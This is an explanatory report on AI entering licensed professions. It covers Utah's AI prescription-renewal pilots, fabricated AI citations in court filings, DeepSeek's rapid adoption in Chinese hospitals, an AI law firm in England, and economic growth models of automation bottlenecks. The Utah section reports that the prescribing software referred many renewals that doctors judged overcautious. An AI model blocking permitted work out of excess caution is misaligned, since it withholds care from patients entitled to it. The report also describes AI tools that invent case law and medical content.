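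The proposals might also make it easier to delegate authority to AI, which the AMA does not intend. Unclear liability is one obstacle to delegation, and a law that made insured developers pay would remove it. A small precedent is IDx-DR, a system that the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Its maker bought malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses. If more developers did so, hospitals would have one less reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature on routine decisions.

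### What managers and professionals report

Legal rules slow adoption only if they influence the people who make the decision. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,245 American managers in August 2019. Some read about a proposed federal law on algorithms, some about the regulator for their own industry, and some about California's privacy law. Another group read a reminder that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already applied to AI. A control group read about similar concerns, such as safety and bias, without any mention of regulation. All then estimated how many business processes, from none to ten or more, would use AI the following year.

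The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the proposed federal law reduced it by 0.55, or about 16 per cent, and the reminder of existing law reduced it by at least as much. Since the reminder described no new obligation, thinking about liability seems to have been enough to change managers' plans. Reading about their own industry's regulator had no significant effect across the whole sample.

The cuts did not match how strictly each industry is licensed. Retail managers cut their plans by 23 to 28 per cent, whichever type of regulation they read about. Managers in health care, which included drug and biotechnology companies, cut theirs in response to the proposed federal law and the reminder, but not significantly in response to the privacy law. Transport managers did not significantly change their plans, but only about 230 of them took part, spread over five groups, so the experiment could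 easily have missed a moderate effect. One possible explanation for the difference between retail and health care is that hospital managers think about lawsuits all the time, while the idea was newer to shop managers.

The reductions came mainly from firms with revenue under $10 million. Managers who read about the proposed law also moved 3 percentage points more of their AI budget into planning, partly at the expense of staff training. Lee and colleagues measured intentions in a survey of about seven minutes, three years before ChatGPT, so the percentages are a poor guide to 2026. They also found that uncertainty about existing law can deter firms as much as a new statute, which is more likely to still hold.

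For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed six people in medicine, two in law, four in journalism and four in the public sector. Interviewees worried about being sued, losing their licences and damaging their reputations, and several did not know who would be liable for an AI error. Some suppliers offered to compensate law firms for a chatbot's mistakes, but the lawyer remained answerable to the client. One interviewee in medicine did not want to "be told what to do" by AI unless the supplier also took over the liability.

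Liability did not fully explain adoption, because lawyers already used AI for electronic discovery, the search through large sets of documents for evidence, despite the risk of missing something or exposing confidential material. The medical interviewees said that doctors seldom used comparable tools to search patients' histories. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to money and familiarity. Discovery is an old and tedious stage of litigation, and software makes it cheaper for clients and lets firms take on more cases. Doctors were less convinced that the tools added anything to their existing methods. Only two interviewees came from law, one of them mainly a researcher, so the comparison can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish how common these attitudes are.

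### Protecting the public or protecting incumbents

Defenders of licensing argue that clients cannot judge professional work. A patient usually cannot tell in time whether a prescription is right. Audit is an even clearer case, because the company chooses and pays the auditor, but investors rely on the result. Their trust depends on the auditor being independent and able to lose its registration. Even if an AI system produced equally accurate opinions, someone with as much to lose would still have to stand behind them.

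Critics answer that licences also protect the people who hold them. In *An Institutional Taxonomy of Adoption of Innovation in the Classic Professions*, Cordasco, Gherhes and Brooks (2021) discuss law, accounting, medicine and architecture, where self-regulation limits competition from outsiders and among members. They predict that professionals will welcome technology that makes existing routines more efficient and resist technology that takes over tasks requiring expert judgement. The paper has no data, but radiologists' acceptance of mammography software and anaesthetists' opposition to Sedasys fit the prediction.

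Cordasco and colleagues suggest that professionals resist because they identify with their work, believe it benefits society, and may face disapproval from colleagues if they hand it to a machine, rather than out of greed. Motives are therefore hard to separate, since a doctor who opposes an AI prescriber may be protecting her patients, her income and her idea of what a doctor is at the same time.

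Evidence on licensing in general gives the critics some support. A 2015 White House review concluded that licensing raised prices and that most studies did not find better quality or safety. But those studies mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones, often in lower-risk occupations, and do not show that patients would be safe if anyone could prescribe. The right comparison also depends on what help people could get without AI. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A ban on AI advice may protect a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer from bad advice but leave them with no advice at all.

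Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that this tension will grow. The law still reserves the final act for a licence-holder, but AI increasingly helps to write the diagnosis, the contract review or the audit opinion. The limited number of licence-holders keeps prices high while the cost of producing the work falls. Lovén expects the resulting profits to become politically unstable. The essay is an opinion piece and does not measure any of this. Part of a professional's fee also pays for accepting liability, and AI does not eliminate that cost.

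Lovén would keep licences but change what they certify. A narrower credential could cover one AI-assisted procedure, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for some types of aircraft. Another could make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, so she would pay for harm even if she had been careful. She would have a strong reason to check the work, but few professionals would sign unless an insurer covered them.

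## Case reports: what happened when AI entered licensed work quickly

Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions when it opened a pilot in January 2026. Seven months later, a doctor was still approving every renewal. AI entered licensed work much faster where nobody needed permission to use it, mostly in advisory roles. Lawyers filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, patients asked ChatGPT about their symptoms, and hundreds of Chinese hospitals installed the same language model within months of its release.

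### How Utah waived its prescribing rules

In a regulatory sandbox, a state waives some rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024, along with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company signs an agreement with the office and with the agency that regulates its field. The agreement can last up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

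Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, signed its agreement in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal. The division also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry a doctor's name even though no doctor has looked at the case, but Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that the renewal came from an AI system.

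A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national database of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also request a doctor. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note on the pilot, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

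The agreement covered about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excluded controlled drugs and injections but included blood thinners and steroids, which can do serious harm if a patient's circumstances have changed.

Doctronic had little direct evidence that its software could decide whether someone should stay on the same drug for another three months. Its proposal cited a study, co-written by its two founders, that compared the software with doctors in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Those consultations involved choosing a treatment for a new complaint, which is a different task.

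The plan was to reduce human review in phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors would check every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would check every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and from then on they would check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The agreement listed how often doctors agreed with the software as a benchmark but set no minimum.

The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to the next phase, and the office must approve the move. The second phase may have become looser, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 per cent of cases instead of all of them.

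### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The software had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

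Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor accepted 65 or 66 of these and the second accepted about four more, which left about two that neither accepted. The software referred the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, and doctors considered about nine of those referrals overcautious. The state's office considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

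The 91 per cent figure is the better measure. Only renewals that the first doctor had questioned went to a second, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two doctors each approved 91 per cent of renewals at random, without reading them, 99 per cent of renewals (1 − 0.09²) would get at least one approval.

Even the lower figure supports only a modest conclusion, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and may have been inclined to agree with its product. They also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The results are reasonable evidence that the software does not routinely recommend renewals that doctors find unacceptable, but they don't establish that patients are as safe as with an ordinary renewal, because the data sheet included no such comparison.

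Small samples also reveal little about rare errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (3 ÷ 250), at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would issue 1,200 dangerous prescriptions. The later phases would provide larger samples, but only after patients had received the drugs.

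About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients. The office has since started an independent review of the results.

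### The medical board's call to halt the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, and that without one a patient might stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The chair, a family doctor named Alan Smith, later said that the board was essentially told "you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

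The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every decision and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. The department reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that the board had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing its letter outside an open meeting. The state offered to share data and consult the board on future proposals, and the two sides later formed a joint working group.

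The state defended the first phase well, but its answer was less convincing about the third, in which most patients would get their drugs without a doctor looking at the case. The board's late involvement also casts doubt on the idea that licensing keeps professionals in control, since an office and a licensing division could waive the rule without the consent of the doctors who advise on it.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the medical argument. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that the prescription database lacks laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent appointments. This information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But the office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record. Doctronic would have to recommend that the patient share the record or have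 a free video visit, and the patient could decline both.

The office reasonably worried that a strict rule might exclude the people who find renewals hardest to get, since about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Software also should not have to meet a standard that ordinary care does not meet. The office noted that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills without a doctor's approval.

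The memorandum is harder to defend where it argues that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also asked for current laboratory results before the software could renew certain blood thinners, and for a blood test from patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, and all of these drugs were on the list. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since removed it along with the headache drug butalbital.

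### Insurance and the right to sue

Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy explicitly covering its AI system. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a court had enforced those terms, the insurance would have been of little use to an injured patient. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to be insured before enrolling anyone.

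Michelle Mello of Stanford University had raised the problem in March. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her commentary, also criticises the lack of a plan for independent evaluation and warns that patients might lose contact with their doctors. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for visits, where they may find other health problems. An agreement rate cannot detect the lost contact, because the renewal itself may be correct.

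Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond it required a new decision by the office. The pilot is legally easy to reverse, because the ordinary prescribing rules apply again as soon as the office ends it. It would be harder to reverse in practice if thousands of patients had stopped seeing a doctor and depended on the service for their tablets.

### More pilots in Utah and elsewhere

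Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, by early April 2026, before publishing the first pilot's results. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes the new pilot as narrow. The software can renew some antidepressants and similar drugs for patients already taking them, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). It must pass the case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

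Legion's agreement sets numerical thresholds, which Doctronic's did not. Doctors must agree with the software in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Neither of Doctronic's published figures would meet the first threshold, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

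By October 2026 Utah had gone beyond renewals. It allowed Nolla Health's software to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, with two doctors approving each prescription at first. To leave this stage, the software must reach 95 per cent agreement and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Utah also allowed another company, Expect Fitness, to assess patients and deliver physical therapy exercises. These steps fit Mello's worry about "scope creep", in which an approved system gradually takes on more with less scrutiny than it first received. But each new use in Utah has had its own agreement, and the later agreements have stricter tests.

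Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, ABC News reported. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. They regard the software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it has become a medical device, which the FDA regulates.

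The FDA had already relaxed its position on other products. In January 2026 it issued guidance under which many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could reach clinics without its review, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026). A federal health research agency has also started funding a programme to build AI agents that manage heart disease.

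### Staff and patients who did not ask

The state knows when Doctronic renews a prescription, but nobody has a comparable record of professionals using AI without approval. In June 2025 NHS England warned that doctors were widely using unapproved software to record and summarise consultations, which risked breaching data protection and clinical safety rules. Individual doctors or practices had chosen to use the software, often to save time on notes. A hospital can ban such a tool in a day, but it may not be able to retrieve patient data staff have already sent to a supplier.

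Official testing can reveal an AI tool's faults, though it does not guarantee that the tool works well. In Ontario, staff from the provincial health agency and ministry evaluated 20 suppliers of AI tools and found at least one problem with each. More than half of the tools produced incorrect medical information, such as the wrong drug, and 45 per cent invented content, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). The findings apply to products in use up to summer 2025. A doctor trying a tool on a few patients would probably notice some of these errors, but could not compare 20 suppliers.

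Patients can bypass the professional. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that same month it launched a version that can use their medical records. The company's policy paper, *Keeping patients first*, supports the current division of responsibility, in which the FDA regulates devices and states regulate medical practice. A general chatbot answering a question about chest pain doesn't fit neatly into either category. It needs no licensing board's approval to answer and has no licence that a board could revoke.

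In 2025 American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. One case shows that such harm can happen but not how often, and doctors don't usually publish case reports about patients whom a chatbot correctly sent to an emergency department.

Legal clients also bypass professionals. Lynn White, a tenant in California, used AI tools to help appeal her eviction, and won. Other litigants have lost credibility or money by filing arguments they could not check. Bypassing professionals counts against the hypothesis that slow professions hold back everything that depends on them. But a chatbot can only help a client prepare. It cannot issue a prescription, and a court still has to decide the case.

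### Invented citations in court

Language models can produce a convincing case name, reference and quotation for a judgment that does not exist. The first widely reported example came in 2023, when two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief with six invented cases. They had used ChatGPT for research and at first stood by the cases when the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

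Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by November. Charlotin said he had gone from finding about two cases a week to two or three a day. If that pace held, the total would now be well over 1,000. Part of the rise may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully, and the database excludes false citations that nobody caught. The recorded cases are also a tiny share of the millions that courts handle each year.

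Sanctions for filing unchecked AI citations have become heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow from a case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients. She wrote that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring the practice. One of the three had used ChatGPT without the approval that the firm's policy required, and the firm had no step that stopped an unchecked citation from reaching the court.

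In England, the High Court considered an £89 million claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI and his solicitor had relied on it, reversing their usual roles. In June 2025, the court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who submit false material could face contempt proceedings.

Court staff have made the same mistake. Two American federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025, and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a clerk a similar service, Perplexity, in the other. Neither draft had gone through the judge's normal checks. In all of these cases a human formally made the decision, so they are failures of advisory use. They also give reason to doubt that a required signature preserves oversight, because each document had one.

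Courts are better placed than clinics to catch such errors, because an opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation and can do so in minutes. A patient who gets a plausible but wrong summary of their consultation has no opponent checking it. The steady flow of court cases is therefore partly a sign that lawyers and courts detect these mistakes well, and a lack of similar reports from medicine would be poor evidence that doctors make fewer of them.

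### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download and run it without paying for a licence, and suppliers soon sold servers with the model already installed. A hospital could keep patient data on its own premises, which removed one common objection to chatbots. At least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by that spring, according to researchers including Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University. In the medical journal JAMA, they raised concerns about this adoption and questioned whether it was too fast, too soon.

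Hospital managers made most of these decisions while officials were encouraging the use of AI and competitors were announcing their own installations. DeepSeek had tested the model mainly on mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and a high score on those tests is weak evidence of how well it handles a patient with several illnesses. Wong and his co-authors worried that doctors would rely on plausible but false answers. They also pointed out that hospitals running the model themselves must protect it from hackers, which many have little experience doing.

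The number of hospitals that installed AI probably overstates how much care changed. An installation might help doctors in one department write notes, or answer patients' questions about where to go. Some hospitals also used AI to support diagnosis, but a doctor remained responsible. Adoption was abrupt and, by the standards of medical testing, unprepared. No one published a systematic count of errors across the hospitals, so we don't know whether patients were harmed.

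Chinese authorities let AI advise doctors but not act in their place. National rules from 2022 prohibited AI from replacing doctors in online consultations and from generating prescriptions automatically. In February 2025, while hospitals were still installing DeepSeek, Hunan province repeated the ban on automatic prescriptions. In November the national government published a plan for AI assistance to reach nearly all primary care by 2030. China has promoted advisory use much more than Utah has, but it forbids the automatic prescribing that Utah is testing.

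### An AI-based law firm in England

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) let AI into legal work more gradually. In spring 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, its first firm to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the small claims court. A reminder costs £2, so the firm can pursue debts that would not be worth an ordinary solicitor's time.

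Before authorising Garfield, the SRA asked how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the most obvious source of invented citations. The client has to approve each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other firms. One founder, the litigator Philip Young, planned to check all output at first and only samples later.

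That plan resembles Utah's phases and has the same weakness. Once the firm checks only samples, clients will approve most letters themselves, and they may not recognise a legal error. But the stakes are lower, because a badly drafted claim for £800 may cost the client that money and some court fees, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill. The SRA can also withdraw authorisation or impose conditions. It has published no trial comparing Garfield's results with those of ordinary solicitors, so the case is better evidence about careful authorisation than about the quality of Garfield's work.

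### Which cases were abrupt and unprepared

| Case | Who decided | Testing beforehand | Ease of reversal | Abrupt? | Unprepared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah renewals | State office and licensing division | Company study of a different task; expert review of the plan | Easy in law, harder if patients come to depend on it | The waiver was; use was not | Partly |
| Unapproved use by professionals | Individual workers | Usually none by the employer | Easy to ban, hard to enforce | Yes | Mostly |
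| Patients and litigants using chatbots | Patients and litigants | None specific to the person's case | Very hard | Yes | Mostly |
| DeepSeek in hospitals | Hospital managers | General benchmarks, local trials of unknown quality | Possible, one hospital at a time | Yes | Largely |
| Garfield.Law | Professional regulator | Review of the firm's safeguards | Easy while the firm is small | No | No obvious sign |

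The people least able to test AI often adopted it fastest. A clerk or a patient needs only a free account to use AI, while a company that wants to prescribe with it needs two state agencies to agree. Regulators sensibly concentrated on the use with the greatest potential for harm, but they saw little of the use that was already common.

Like the historical cases, these are a poor guide to how often fast adoption goes wrong, because uneventful use rarely gets reported. They are more useful for showing where the decision to adopt was made. No case involved a long-standing ban on delegated authority ending and a whole profession switching at once. Utah comes closest to removing such a ban, but it did so only for named companies and on terms it could cancel.

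## Growth models: whether slow sectors hold back the rest of the economy

Slow sectors can hold back a whole economy if people need what those sectors provide and cannot easily replace it. In the growth models that economists apply to AI, making four-fifths of an economy infinitely productive might raise total output only fivefold. The size of this effect depends on how easily people can switch to other goods and how soon machines take over the remaining human tasks, and economists disagree about both. Even if slow sectors limit total output, they do not necessarily limit how capable AI becomes.

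### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development around weak links, the tasks essential to output. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably handle 300 miles an hour, but its top speed is limited by the parts that could not.

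Weak links also affect prices. Suppose factories double their output per worker and raise wages. A nursing home that needs as many carers per resident as before must raise wages too, or its staff will leave for the factories. An hour of the same care then costs more. If families keep buying about as much care, it takes a growing share of their spending, and the economy's average growth falls towards that of its slowest sector. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. "Disease" is a little unfair, because the higher price of care comes from progress elsewhere, which also makes society better able to pay it.

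When something becomes abundant, its share of spending can fall. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. They take this as a sign that computing cannot easily replace the other things an economy needs.

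### How much a slow fifth of the economy can matter

Growth economists usually combine the output of different sectors with this formula:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ the output of sector i, and αᵢ that sector's initial share of spending. Every Yᵢ starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one sector's output can replace another's. When σ is below 1, each sector is essential, because total output falls towards zero if any sector's output does. Infinite output in one sector adds only a finite amount to the total.

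With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple enough to work out by hand:

Y = 1 / Σ(αᵢ / Yᵢ)

If AI made sectors with 80 per cent of spending ten times as productive and did not change the other 20 per cent, say medicine, law and personal care, the economy could produce its old output with 0.8/10 + 0.2/1, or 0.28, of the original inputs. Using all its inputs in the same proportions, it could produce 1/0.28, or about 3.6 times, as much as before. The slow sectors' share of spending would rise from 20 per cent to 0.2 × 3.57, or about 71 per cent. Even if the fast sectors became infinitely productive, total output would reach only 1/0.2, or five times its old level.

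The fast sectors in this example do produce ten times as much, and nothing in the formula limits their production. Total output rises less because it measures value, and a tenth phone is worth little to someone who is still waiting for a surgeon.

The example also assumes that everyone stays in their old sector. If workers could move freely, about 44 per cent of them would end up in the slow sectors and total output would rise 4.9-fold. The ceiling with infinite productivity would be 25-fold instead of fivefold. Licensing therefore matters to growth even where AI cannot do any of the licensed work, because it affects how quickly a redundant programmer can become a nurse. If nobody could move and all income went to workers, people in the slow sectors would earn ten times as much as everyone else, which would give outsiders a strong reason to enter those sectors and customers a strong reason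 to find alternatives.

Everything depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for what happens when some part of the economy, with share s of spending, becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives these results:

| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
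| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| The fast sectors in the example (80%) | 1.50 | 1.99 | 5.00 | 125 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. With that value, unlimited free cognitive work would make the United States less than a fifth richer. With σ = 0.75, it would more than triple output.

### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much of past growth came from automation, then simulate the future. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself produces no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

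American statistics record output, capital, labour and incomes back to 1950, but not which tasks machines performed each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated this using OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For car making, they asked it for 100 essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that already existed in 1950, such as attaching tyres. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

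From these figures, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that more capital and labour cannot explain) would not have happened. In an earlier talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of past growth to automation.

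Jones and Tonetti call their use of Deep Research a "heroic measurement", and their robustness checks show how much the results depend on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main historical finding almost vanishes. ChatGPT's account of how factories worked in 1957 could easily be that far off. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get margins of error, but repetition would not catch a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time. Checking a sample of its answers against company records would be a better test. The assumption about σ matters less here, since the share of productivity growth lost is still 57 per cent with σ = 0.1.

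### Two futures in the same model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks (including research), and the extra output pays for more ideas. They run this loop at two speeds.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. No economy can have infinite income, so that date is best read as the point at which growth becomes too fast for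 the model to describe.

A simple approximation from the paper shows why the two futures differ so much. The strength of the loop is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x the rate of automation, and g the growth of total output. Above 1, growth eventually explodes. Below 1, it settles at a steady rate. With h = 0.5 per cent, x = 1.7 per cent and g = 3 per cent, the historical pattern gives a value just under 1. The computer industry's automation rate of about 4 per cent gives about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, even the historical pattern would give 1.3. The choice of σ therefore helps decide whether the model's economy explodes at all, though a value slightly above 1 would still take many decades to show.

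Jones and Tonetti also vary how far automation eventually goes. In one version, people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. But if automation continues at its historical pace, this version would be indistinguishable from full automation for the next 75 years. A law that permanently reserved a few essential tasks for humans would therefore reduce growth only slightly within the lifetime of anyone who voted for it, but a great deal later. If automation moved at the computer industry's pace, the law would substantially slow growth by mid-century.

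These numbers come from the version of 29 March 2026, which carries a warning that they may change, and they have changed. According to Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the February version put output 19 per cent higher by 2060, compared with 13 per cent in the March version. In his May slides, Jones renames the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raises its growth rate for 2040 from 9.6 to 13 per cent, while the slow case moves by only about a tenth of a point. By July he was using σ = 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's published essay gives a result consistent with that value, that replacing half of all inputs to the economy would raise GDP by only 19 per cent. The slow scenario is therefore fairly stable across versions, while the fast one has changed substantially.

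### Why critics expect faster growth

Many other models assume that tasks can replace one another more easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists calibrated models of AI-driven growth that set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. Jones and Tonetti defend their lower number with studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. One review of those studies finds an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard such figures as an upper limit because firms can also automate new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is for a fixed set of tasks.

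That defence is fair for the past, but the estimates reflect what people could buy at the time. A chatbot that explains a blood test replaces at least some visits to the doctor, which faster computers never did. Historical estimates cannot rule out that AI will make more services interchangeable, which would raise σ.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects more to the speed of automation. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical human by around 2030. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. His main evidence is that AI has quickly caught up with humans on cognitive tests and that better software seems to be making robots more dexterous. The tests are strong evidence about office work but much weaker evidence about physical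 work such as lifting a patient or wiring a house. He makes a stronger point about Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from current AI.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, so nobody in it can aim research at a bottleneck. In practice, if surgery became the most expensive thing in the economy, investors would invest heavily in surgical robots. Coey would also add digital workers, a kind of labour that firms can expand by buying more computers. He doubts that workers and machines only compete for tasks, since AI often helps a person do a task better. He concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

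Jones and Tonetti fix the list of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of performing them, as when a tractor replaces an ox. But sometimes a new product removes a task. Developing film was an essential step in photography for over a century, and it stopped being a weak link when cameras no longer used film, without anyone having to automate the darkroom completely. A model with a fixed list of tasks leaves out this possibility, so it probably overstates how long an old bottleneck lasts.

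But American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. The critics have to explain why AI will break that pattern when a hundred-million-fold improvement in computing did not. Their best answer is that earlier machines always left people a large set of essential tasks, so there is no historical case of the last of those tasks disappearing. That may well be right, but it also means that we can't use the historical record to test their answer.

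### When AI research is the thing AI automates

In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, fully automating software research, together with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, produces explosive growth within six years.

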